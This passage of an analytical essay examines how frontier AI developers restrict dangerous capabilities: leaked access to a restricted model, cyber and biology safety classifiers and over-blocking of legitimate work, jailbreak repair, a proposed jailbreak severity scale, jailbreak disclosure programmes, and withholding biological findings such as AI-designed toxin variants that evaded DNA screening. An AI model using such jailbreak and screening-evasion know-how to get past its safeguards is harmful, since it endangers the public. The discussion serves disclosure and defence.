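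One way to reach more defenders is to give them the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or an alert, so the customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. This is a sensible compromise, but a patch for an unknown flaw still shows the customer where the flaw is. The product's maker therefore has to make sure customers scan only their own code.

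Many volunteer maintainers, by contrast, have already received more reports than they can handle. Anthropic's $100 million in credits was 25 times its direct donations. Credits can pay for a model to write a patch but not for a maintainer to check it. The $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August also consists of credits, although one of its main purposes is patching known flaws.

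### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Unauthorized people can get into a restricted model, and in the best-documented case they did so immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had taken from another company.

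The group's source showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, and said the group was not using the model for cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access. He also said China must already have the model, but he was guessing from how easily the forum's members had got in.

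The arithmetic supports Lindner's general point. If each organisation again has an independent 1% chance of a leak, expanding access from 50 organisations to 200 raises the chance of at least one leak from about 40% to 87%. Giving more organisations access to address the complaint about unfairness therefore makes a leak more likely.

But leaked access does less lasting harm than a leaked flaw, since the developer can cut off the intruder by closing the account. (Stolen weights would be much worse.) The developer has to notice the intrusion first, and the forum's members reportedly still had access two weeks after they got in. Criminals also trade in companies' stolen AI credentials, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes, though this is not evidence that anyone has bought access to a restricted model this way.

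OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key since 1 September. A key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it wouldn't stop an employee or contractor from abusing their own access. Checking users' identities also can't prevent harm from misalignment, in which the model acts against its user's intentions. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards can cause such harm and advises customers to run them in isolation from sensitive systems.

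### The charge of marketing

Some critics think companies restrict models partly to make the models look impressive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

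The UK institute's result is evidence against Schneier's denial. Mozilla also found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is weaker evidence, because Mozilla searched different versions and may have searched harder with Mythos Preview. Altman's objection weakened somewhat when OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety tests and restricted its strongest cybersecurity features.

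Schneier's other complaint, that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the data, was stronger. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses it. For each finding in the ledger, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of the details while they are still secret. Once it publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't change a finding unnoticed. But the ledger had only 7,349 entries on 2 November, about a fifth of the number of possible flaws, and it doesn't cover what the partners found in their own software.

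A company can be right to restrict a model even if it enjoys the publicity. The desire for publicity matters mainly because it gives the company a reason to exaggerate the danger at launch and, later, how much the defenders' head start achieved.

### When a head start has been long enough

Once an equally capable model is widely available, researchers could test whether early access helped defenders. They could run that model on software as it was when the restriction began, then check how many of the serious flaws it finds already have patches and how many users have installed them. Counting the months of restricted access or the flaws found would not answer the question.

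Suppose the new model finds 100 serious flaws in a program, the maker has already patched 80 of them, and 75% of users have installed each patch. If each flaw on each user's computer counts as one opening for attackers, defenders have closed 80% × 75%, or 60%, of the openings, and 40% remain. If the maker had patched only 12 of the 100, which is roughly the share of Anthropic's open-source reports with a known patch, 91% would remain. Finding more flaws would do little to reduce that share until maintainers could patch them faster.

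The head start defenders need would differ between programs. Six months may be plenty for a browser that updates itself but far too short for hospital equipment. A developer could account for this by delaying release until patches had reached most users of a few especially important programs. Anthropic instead based its decision to release Fable on its safeguards. Less than three weeks before the release, it knew of patches for only 6% of the open-source flaws it had reported. Releasing the model was reasonable only if the classifiers could protect users until patches were available and installed.

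Researchers could also compare attacks on the partners' products with attacks on similar products whose makers had no access, although the comparison would be complicated by the partners being bigger targets with larger security teams. They could use the ledger to learn why a particular attack succeeded. If attackers exploit a flaw that Anthropic had listed months earlier, defenders found it in time but the repair was too slow. If the flaw isn't in the ledger or the partners' records, defenders probably missed it, in which case more time for patching wouldn't have helped.

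## Blocking dangerous answers and repairing the blocks

Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5 depended heavily on the model's safety classifiers. A classifier can mistakenly allow a harmful request or block a legitimate one. If a developer only moves the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

### Four categories of cyber request

In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block. The list sorts requests into four categories, mainly by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

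| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's system to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
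| Benign use | Writing secure code, installing patches, analysing malware, asking about old flaws | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as checking whether a program can evade antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these anyway because they do a lot of damage in real attacks. With high-risk dual use, a hired tester and a criminal may type the same request. Only the tester has the system owner's permission, which a classifier can't verify from the text alone.

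Searching for vulnerabilities falls into one of the two dual-use categories, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This is a sensible use of marginal risk, but it is hard for a classifier to apply because nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone has found it. A request to check a file reads the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or an error that experts have missed for 27 years. A classifier that also checks the model's answers can catch some of these cases later. The boundary between the categories also changes each time another company releases a better model, so Anthropic has to keep testing what its rivals' models can find.

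### The safety margin

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 answers only requests that look very clearly safe, and a weaker model answers the rest.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more legitimate requests a wide margin blocks for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets a million security questions a day and 100 of them are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 2% of the legitimate ones, or about 20,000. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 10% of the legitimate ones, or about 100,000. The wide margin therefore blocks almost 9,000 more legitimate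 requests for each of the nine additional harmful ones it stops. That may be justified if one harmful answer could help someone shut down a hospital, but not if it would only help them deface a website.

Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. At 1% per attempt, the chance is 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a weakness that lets one request through may let many through. But repetition can still raise the chance of success, so developers also look for repeated attempts. In 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks.

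At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. In a small example from Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the classifier switched the conversation to an older model. Madhavapeddy, a defender, lost some time when Fable refused to help him with the OCaml flaw, and he used a Chinese model instead. The block would not have stopped an attacker who knew about that model.

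Anthropic's three levels of vetted access are meant to help such users, because the company can check who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic still forbids some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns approved users that the classifiers will sometimes block permitted work. Individual applicants, including volunteer maintainers, can get only the level called Defense Access. Anthropic tries to answer applications within seven business days, which is too long for a maintainer who has just received a report of a flaw that attackers are already using, so maintainers would have to apply before they need the access.

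### Biology, where the margin was widest

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, according to the company's tests. Harmful and useful work in biology are also hard to tell apart. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic estimated that a more precise classifier would take weeks or months, so it chose to release the model with a crude one and refine it later.

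On 7 August, Anthropic announced a better classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then made new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional researchers could not use it for much of their work.

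Retraining can be better than moving the boundary, because a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure for how many it missed, so it is unclear whether this one improves on both. If the old classifier missed one dangerous request in 1,000 and the new one misses five, the increase could matter more than the 85%.

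Over-blocking can also cause serious problems in biology. In July, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This was probably the outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) described in early May. Fable 5 came out a month later, so its unusually wide margin presumably didn't cause the block. It isn't clear how long the researchers were blocked or whether this slowed the response to the outbreak.

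Moving the boundary between allowed and blocked questions would not have solved the CDC's problem, because a scientist trying to stop an outbreak can ask the same question about a virus as someone trying to start one. But the CDC is an easy customer to identify, and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards already allowed the company to exempt some users from the classifiers. It could have arranged access for public health agencies before an outbreak. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals models with looser biology safeguards.

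Loosening the safeguards for everyone would be riskier than loosening them only for vetted users, as ChatGPT's answers about poisons showed. But vetting isn't complete protection, since a trained scientist with a real job can still intend harm.

### Repairing a jailbreak

A developer that runs its own model can fix a jailbreak without waiting for users to install a patch. The developer first reproduces the jailbreak and works out which answers it unblocks. It then trains the classifier on examples, checks how many legitimate requests the new version blocks, and deploys it.

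After Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic repaired them in less than three weeks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and said the answers that still get through might contain information too vague to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed they were very strong.

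However, the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A commenter on Willison's blog had anticipated this problem in June. The commenter argued that the prompts worked because they were requests for defensive help, and that a model unable to give such help would be worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. One such repair may be tolerable, but if each repair blocked another 0.1% of legitimate requests, 50 repairs would block about 5%. Developers therefore need to refine old repairs, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

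The urgency of a repair depends on what the jailbreak unblocks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only requests inside the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak is less serious than a universal one because it unblocks only one kind of dangerous help. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

Developers can keep fixing jailbreaks, but they shouldn't expect to fix them all. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can resist every possible prompt. Finding a prompt that gets through could take ten minutes or ten months, however. The UK AI Security Institute found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another, which suggests that developers have a lot of control over how difficult that is.

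Since the developer both makes and installs the repair, an embargo on a jailbreak can usually be much shorter than one on a software flaw. But the same technique may work on other companies' models, so publishing it after only one company has repaired its model could expose the others.

An embargo does little for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can remove their refusals, and developers can't repair released copies centrally.

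### A scale for severity

A developer with many jailbreaks to repair has to decide which to fix first, and may have to explain to a government why one report is an emergency and another is not. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

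The level depends on four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools give the same help | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
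| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models an attack requires | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

Reviewers start with capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and classify the jailbreak as CJS-0, however easy or famous it is. Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick repair, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another one.

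*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while one that produces a well-known kind of database attack found in ordinary tutorials is CJS-0.

The factors behind expected harm normally multiply, but their scores can be added if each extra point stands for a several-fold increase. Adding points then multiplies the quantities behind them, as adding logarithms does. The stop at zero also fits multiplication, because if the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it makes no difference how many of them have it. A zero on one of the other three scores doesn't rule out harm. For example, a secret technique can score zero for discoverability and still be dangerous, because the secret may get out.

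That makes discoverability the score most likely to change suddenly. A jailbreak that a researcher reports privately scores zero while it stays secret, but it gets the maximum if the researcher later posts it online. A developer deciding how quickly to fix a jailbreak should also calculate the level it would have if it became public that day.

### Log4Shell at different dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a jailbreak that gets a model to identify Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have been very valuable to attackers, and its level would have reflected that. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

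The score is harder to interpret for a date between these two. A few days after the flaw became public, anyone could read about it, so a jailbroken model that merely identified it would have added very little and scored low. Yet huge numbers of systems were still unpatched, and the flaw was at its most dangerous. The low score would be correct, because it measures what the jailbreak adds to the danger, not how urgently anyone should patch Log4j. A jailbreak that got the model to write a reliable exploit in those few days could still have scored high, if working exploits were scarce.

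The moving baseline also lets companies use their rivals' models as a reason not to fix a jailbreak. If the same jailbreak works on several equally capable models, each company could give it a low score on its own model and leave it unfixed. An earlier scoring system, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, avoids this by rating a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. The CJS draft could avoid it by excluding from the baseline any help that is available only through the same jailbreak.

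Resilient Cyber has a different objection, based on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score doesn't measure whether attackers are using a flaw or whether they could reach it on a particular organisation's computers, and companies wasted a lot of effort patching by score alone. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot matters much less than an identical jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. This objection is strong when attackers hijack someone else's AI system, but it matters less for the misuse that Anthropic's scale mainly addresses, in which attackers open their own account and choose the most useful model.

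Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer it to be run by an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards. Its author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project. The floor rule only partly limits self-serving grades. A company can't lower the level after adding up the scores, but its own staff may have chosen them.

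### Why outsiders struggle to report jailbreaks

Developers can't repair jailbreaks they don't know about, and many of the people who find them work elsewhere. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 3 August 2026) argues that these people often have no safe way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper works for the research programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Both would benefit from better reporting channels, but they also know the existing ones first-hand. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

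According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, where they have them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of answers about building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

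OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay people for reporting jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Researchers who are turned down, or who won't agree to permanent secrecy, have no official way to report these jailbreaks.

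The agreements also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn other companies. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models and the researcher reports it under an agreement with one, telling the other four might breach that agreement, so their models could stay vulnerable.

The companies also decide for themselves how serious a report is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to be lenient, since a developer that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers won't want to confirm a universal jailbreak. Although Gleave's organisation has good contacts at these companies, the companies still dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for repairs. Independent researchers have less influence and more legal risk. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

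Anthropic has a much better channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may warn other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also promised that staff would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. But it doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biology. No developer appears to have created an equally open channel for biological jailbreaks since August.

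### The developers' reasons

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened its cybersecurity channel because of government pressure after Fable 5's suspension. They may well be right, but there is also a good reason to treat biology differently. A finder's notes may contain a correct answer about making a pathogen, which would stay dangerous even after the model was repaired, so it makes sense to keep that answer secret permanently. That doesn't justify permanently barring the finder from saying that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to repair it.

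Google rejects jailbreak disclosure programmes because it thinks that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these, a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form that doesn't guarantee any action. Neither let them describe the method behind a jailbreak. They also dispute Google's reason, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

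Google is probably right that nobody will soon make models immune to jailbreaks. But developers can often block a particular jailbreak quickly, as the Fable 5 repair showed. Long-term research would presumably benefit from real examples too.

Fear of lawsuits may be another reason. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written record of its model's dangers could later help people suing it for negligence, so a company might prefer not to acknowledge reports. This incentive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it explains any particular silence. Developers may also worry that a service with hundreds of millions of users could receive too many complaints about mildly rude answers, and limiting a programme to selected researchers makes the work manageable. A public form that asks for the method, the affected models and the type of harm would filter out many of those complaints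 while still letting anyone submit a report.

### Proposals for better reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower non-disclosure agreements. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable waiting period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. These terms suit the two kinds of knowledge fairly well, since they protect the answers that no repair can make harmless and release the information outsiders need to judge a company's safeguards.

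They also want each developer to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to grade a jailbreak. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent specialist. The developer could overrule the specialist only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. The CJS draft partly does this for cybersecurity. For biology, public criteria would have to be vaguer, because a precise list of the most dangerous answers would be an attention hazard.

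Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to keep reporting channels open all year and share jailbreak data regularly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement that allows members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much the members use it.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC's work with software flaws. It would check who is submitting each report, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how long each model took to repair.

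In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. People who find a flaw can use it if the developer has no reporting channel of its own. The project is still at an early stage, and it can't make developers respond.

A clearinghouse would warn several companies at once, which no single developer's programme can do reliably. But it would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an obvious target for thieves. It could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting weapons-related answers once specialists had graded them, and deleting prompts once every affected company had finished its repair.

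The clearinghouse's deadlines would also be weaker than Project Zero's. A software vendor knows that Project Zero will publish an unpatched flaw, but no responsible organisation would publish a working jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. The clearinghouse could instead publish the developer's name, the severity level and the number of days since the report. That would put some pressure on the developer, but attackers would also learn that the model had a serious jailbreak worth looking for.

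## Withholding biological findings until defences are ready

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a vendor to fix a flaw, but no vendor is responsible for fixing a virus, and the nearest thing to a patch is usually a vaccine. Scientists developed the COVID-19 vaccines in record time, but the first emergency approval still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and billions of people waited longer for a dose. If researchers waited only 90 days to publish a way of making a virus more dangerous, attackers could therefore have years to use it.

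Biologists who find something dangerous can instead publish the result but share some of the details only with selected readers. The US government's advisers tried to arrange this for two bird flu papers in 2011, but failed.

### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 (59%) were fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the virologist Peter Palese thought this death rate was too high because it was based only on people ill enough to go to hospital, while Osterholm and Kelley thought the evidence supported a rate of 30% to 80%. Either way, people were fairly safe as long as the virus did not spread easily between them.

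In 2011 two research groups separately showed that altered versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

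US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to stop or change the papers. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the danger of misuse outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and wild bird monitoring. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days. The pause, which *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* attributes to a group of 40 researchers, lasted about a year.

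Under the board's plan, authorised researchers would still have seen the full papers. But someone would have had to decide who counted as a legitimate flu researcher in dozens of countries, send them the details securely and deal with anyone who passed them on. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to do it.

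In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva led 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries to write a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised papers with more information about how easily the viruses spread. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. In March the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

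The board's official reason was that the work looked less dangerous than it had at first. Berns's account suggests that the board was also influenced by having no way to share the details, so it may have released something that some members would rather have restricted. The six votes against Fouchier's paper are consistent with this. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper since, but that isn't strong evidence that publication was wise, because a biological attack of this kind was unlikely in any given decade.

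### A defence that can be patched

One defence against biological attacks, synthesis screening, does work like software. Most laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, which check both the customer and the sequence. The screening programs mostly look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI tools can now design proteins that may do the same job as a natural one with a quite different sequence.

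In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested this weakness using ricin. They used open-source AI tools to design thousands of altered versions of the toxin. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then checked whether their screening software would flag them. Nearly all passed. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

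They then worked with colleagues from DNA and screening companies to extend the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Wittmann said in Microsoft Research's podcast about the project that they generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each, roughly 70,000 in total. They ran these through four screening tools and used other software to predict which variants would keep the original protein's shape, and so perhaps its function. Before the tools were patched, their results varied a lot, and some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. The team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that patches had greatly improved detection, and that the patched tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Horvitz summarises the paper in *The Paraphrase Project*.

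The remaining 3% would be hard for an attacker to use. Out of 1,000 such variants, the patched tools would miss about 30, but ordering all 1,000 would set off about 970 alarms. An attacker would need to know which 30 to order, and which of those worked. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software while keeping it working.

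The same team later tested the four tools on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, report that two tools performed well without further changes and that upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. But the team expects this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screening has to move towards recognising what a sequence does, though no tool of that kind is ready for daily use.

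The repair is therefore more like an antivirus update than a patch for a single flaw. It covers a family of tricks for a while, and someone has to keep testing it. James Diggans of Twist, one of the paper's authors, would like the study repeated every six months. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years before protein design gradually undermines it.

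### Two weeks to patch and two years to publish

Microsoft's researchers followed the software practice of coordinated disclosure.

| Date | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the weakness and write an internal report | A few DNA companies, workshop participants and officials |
| One to two weeks later | The major screening platforms have a first patch | The same group and the makers of the software |
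| Until mid-2024 | The team tests 72 proteins and improves the patches | A confidential group of partners |
| July 2024 | The team tells the industry's biosecurity consortium about the weakness and the patches | More than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries |
| December 2024 | The team releases a preprint without the most sensitive details | The public |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper | The public, with some data reserved for approved researchers |

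At the October 2023 workshop, a White House biosecurity official held up the report and told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech (2025). Jacob Beal of the research company RTX BBN Technologies, who worked on the patches, said in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that when deciding whom to tell, the group saw no point in excluding anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours, because they were already close enough to the problem.

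The first patch would have fit easily within a 90-day deadline. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full openness, while others thought nobody should ever share such information. Part of the delay may have been harmful, because any DNA company that hadn't received the early patches had to wait about nine months to learn that it needed them.

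### Sharing the details with selected readers

The researchers left some details out of the manuscript they sent to *Science*, and the reviewers asked for them. As a compromise, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, now holds the restricted material in three tiers and decides who can see it. One tier contains the altered sequences. A more sensitive tier also includes whether the screening tools flagged each sequence, which would help an attacker find the 3% that the tools missed. The third contains the software that produced the variants.

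Researchers who want access give their name, their institution and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason to use the data should be able to get it. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS can also release material once the risk has subsided, and hand it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely.

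The IBBIS system has much of what the H5N1 board lacked in 2012: an organisation willing to do the work, money to pay for it and written rules for choosing readers. It also handles an easier case. Beal's remark implies that a skilled person could recreate much of the material, so a leak would save an attacker some work but probably wouldn't be a disaster. IBBIS hasn't yet shown that its system could protect something like the H5N1 details, which specialist laboratories took a long time to find but a reader could pass on in a short message.

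### The case for withholding

Withholding a biological finding protects people if its details would help attackers more than defenders, if the details stay secret, and if somebody uses the extra time to build a defence.

Whether publishing the details helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on how many defenders need them. Only a few dozen companies had to know about the screening weakness, and the researchers could contact them privately. By contrast, laboratories in many countries monitor bird flu and could use the H5N1 findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. But the same findings would also show attackers which changes to make. The laboratory methods are easier to withhold, since monitoring laboratories don't need to know how researchers made the virus, and an imitator would need those methods most. The trial with novices suggests that written instructions do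 little for beginners, so the greater risk presumably comes from trained imitators.

Findings are hard to keep secret when other scientists are working on the same question. Fouchier and Kawaoka reached similar results at about the same time, and Fouchier had described his at a conference in September 2011, before the board had reviewed either paper. Even with every dangerous detail removed, a published paper would have confirmed that such results were possible.

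But secrecy can be useful even if it ends before the defence is finished. Suppose a defence takes ten years to build and someone else would make the finding independently after five years on average. Under the exposure model for software flaws, there is an 86% chance that somebody finds it before the defence is ready, but withholding it would still delay the danger by 4.3 years on average. If independent discovery takes only one year on average, the average delay is about one year, and AI systems that speed up research will make such short delays more common.

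Withholding a finding helps only if people use the time to build defences, and secrecy can get in the way. Vaccine developers can't prepare for a threat they don't know about, and funders are unlikely to pay for the work. The screening study avoided this problem because the people who could write the patches took part from the first weeks. The year-long pause in H5N1 research was less productive. The US government used some of it to write rules for funding such experiments, which was useful but didn't protect anyone from the virus. Ehrlich (2014) found in *H5N1* that two years later there was still no consensus even on oversight.

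A decision to withhold a finding should name who is responsible for building the defence and set a date to review the secrecy. Otherwise, the finding may stay secret, with nobody working on a defence, until someone else publishes it.

### Replication, outbreaks and who decides

Scientists object that they can't check a result without seeing its details. This also matters for safety, because a mistaken warning can direct money to the wrong defence. Alexanian said that signatories of a voluntary pledge on responsible protein design found the screening study more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, many of which contained little data. Tiered access largely solves this problem for researchers at established institutions, but it is harder on independent researchers, who have to explain why they have no affiliation.

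Delay is a more serious objection during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises it against a proposal to restrict some pathogen data, including the data developers use to train biological AI models. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna finalized its vaccine design within days. If every laboratory had needed a committee's approval first, some would have started weeks later. An exemption for viruses that are already spreading would solve most of this problem, and it would give up little security because an attacker gains less from a virus that is already widespread. The exemption would have to exist before the outbreak, though, since nobody will want to negotiate it during one.

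The hardest objection to withholding findings is about who gets to decide. In the H5N1 case, a US panel advised on Dutch research into a virus that was killing people mainly in Asia and Egypt. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the panel did not intend the United States to dominate a global issue. Still, countries with outbreaks had reason to be suspicious. Indonesia had stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the World Health Organization in 2007 because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. A country that supplies samples but can't read the results may well stop supplying them, which would damage monitoring for everyone.

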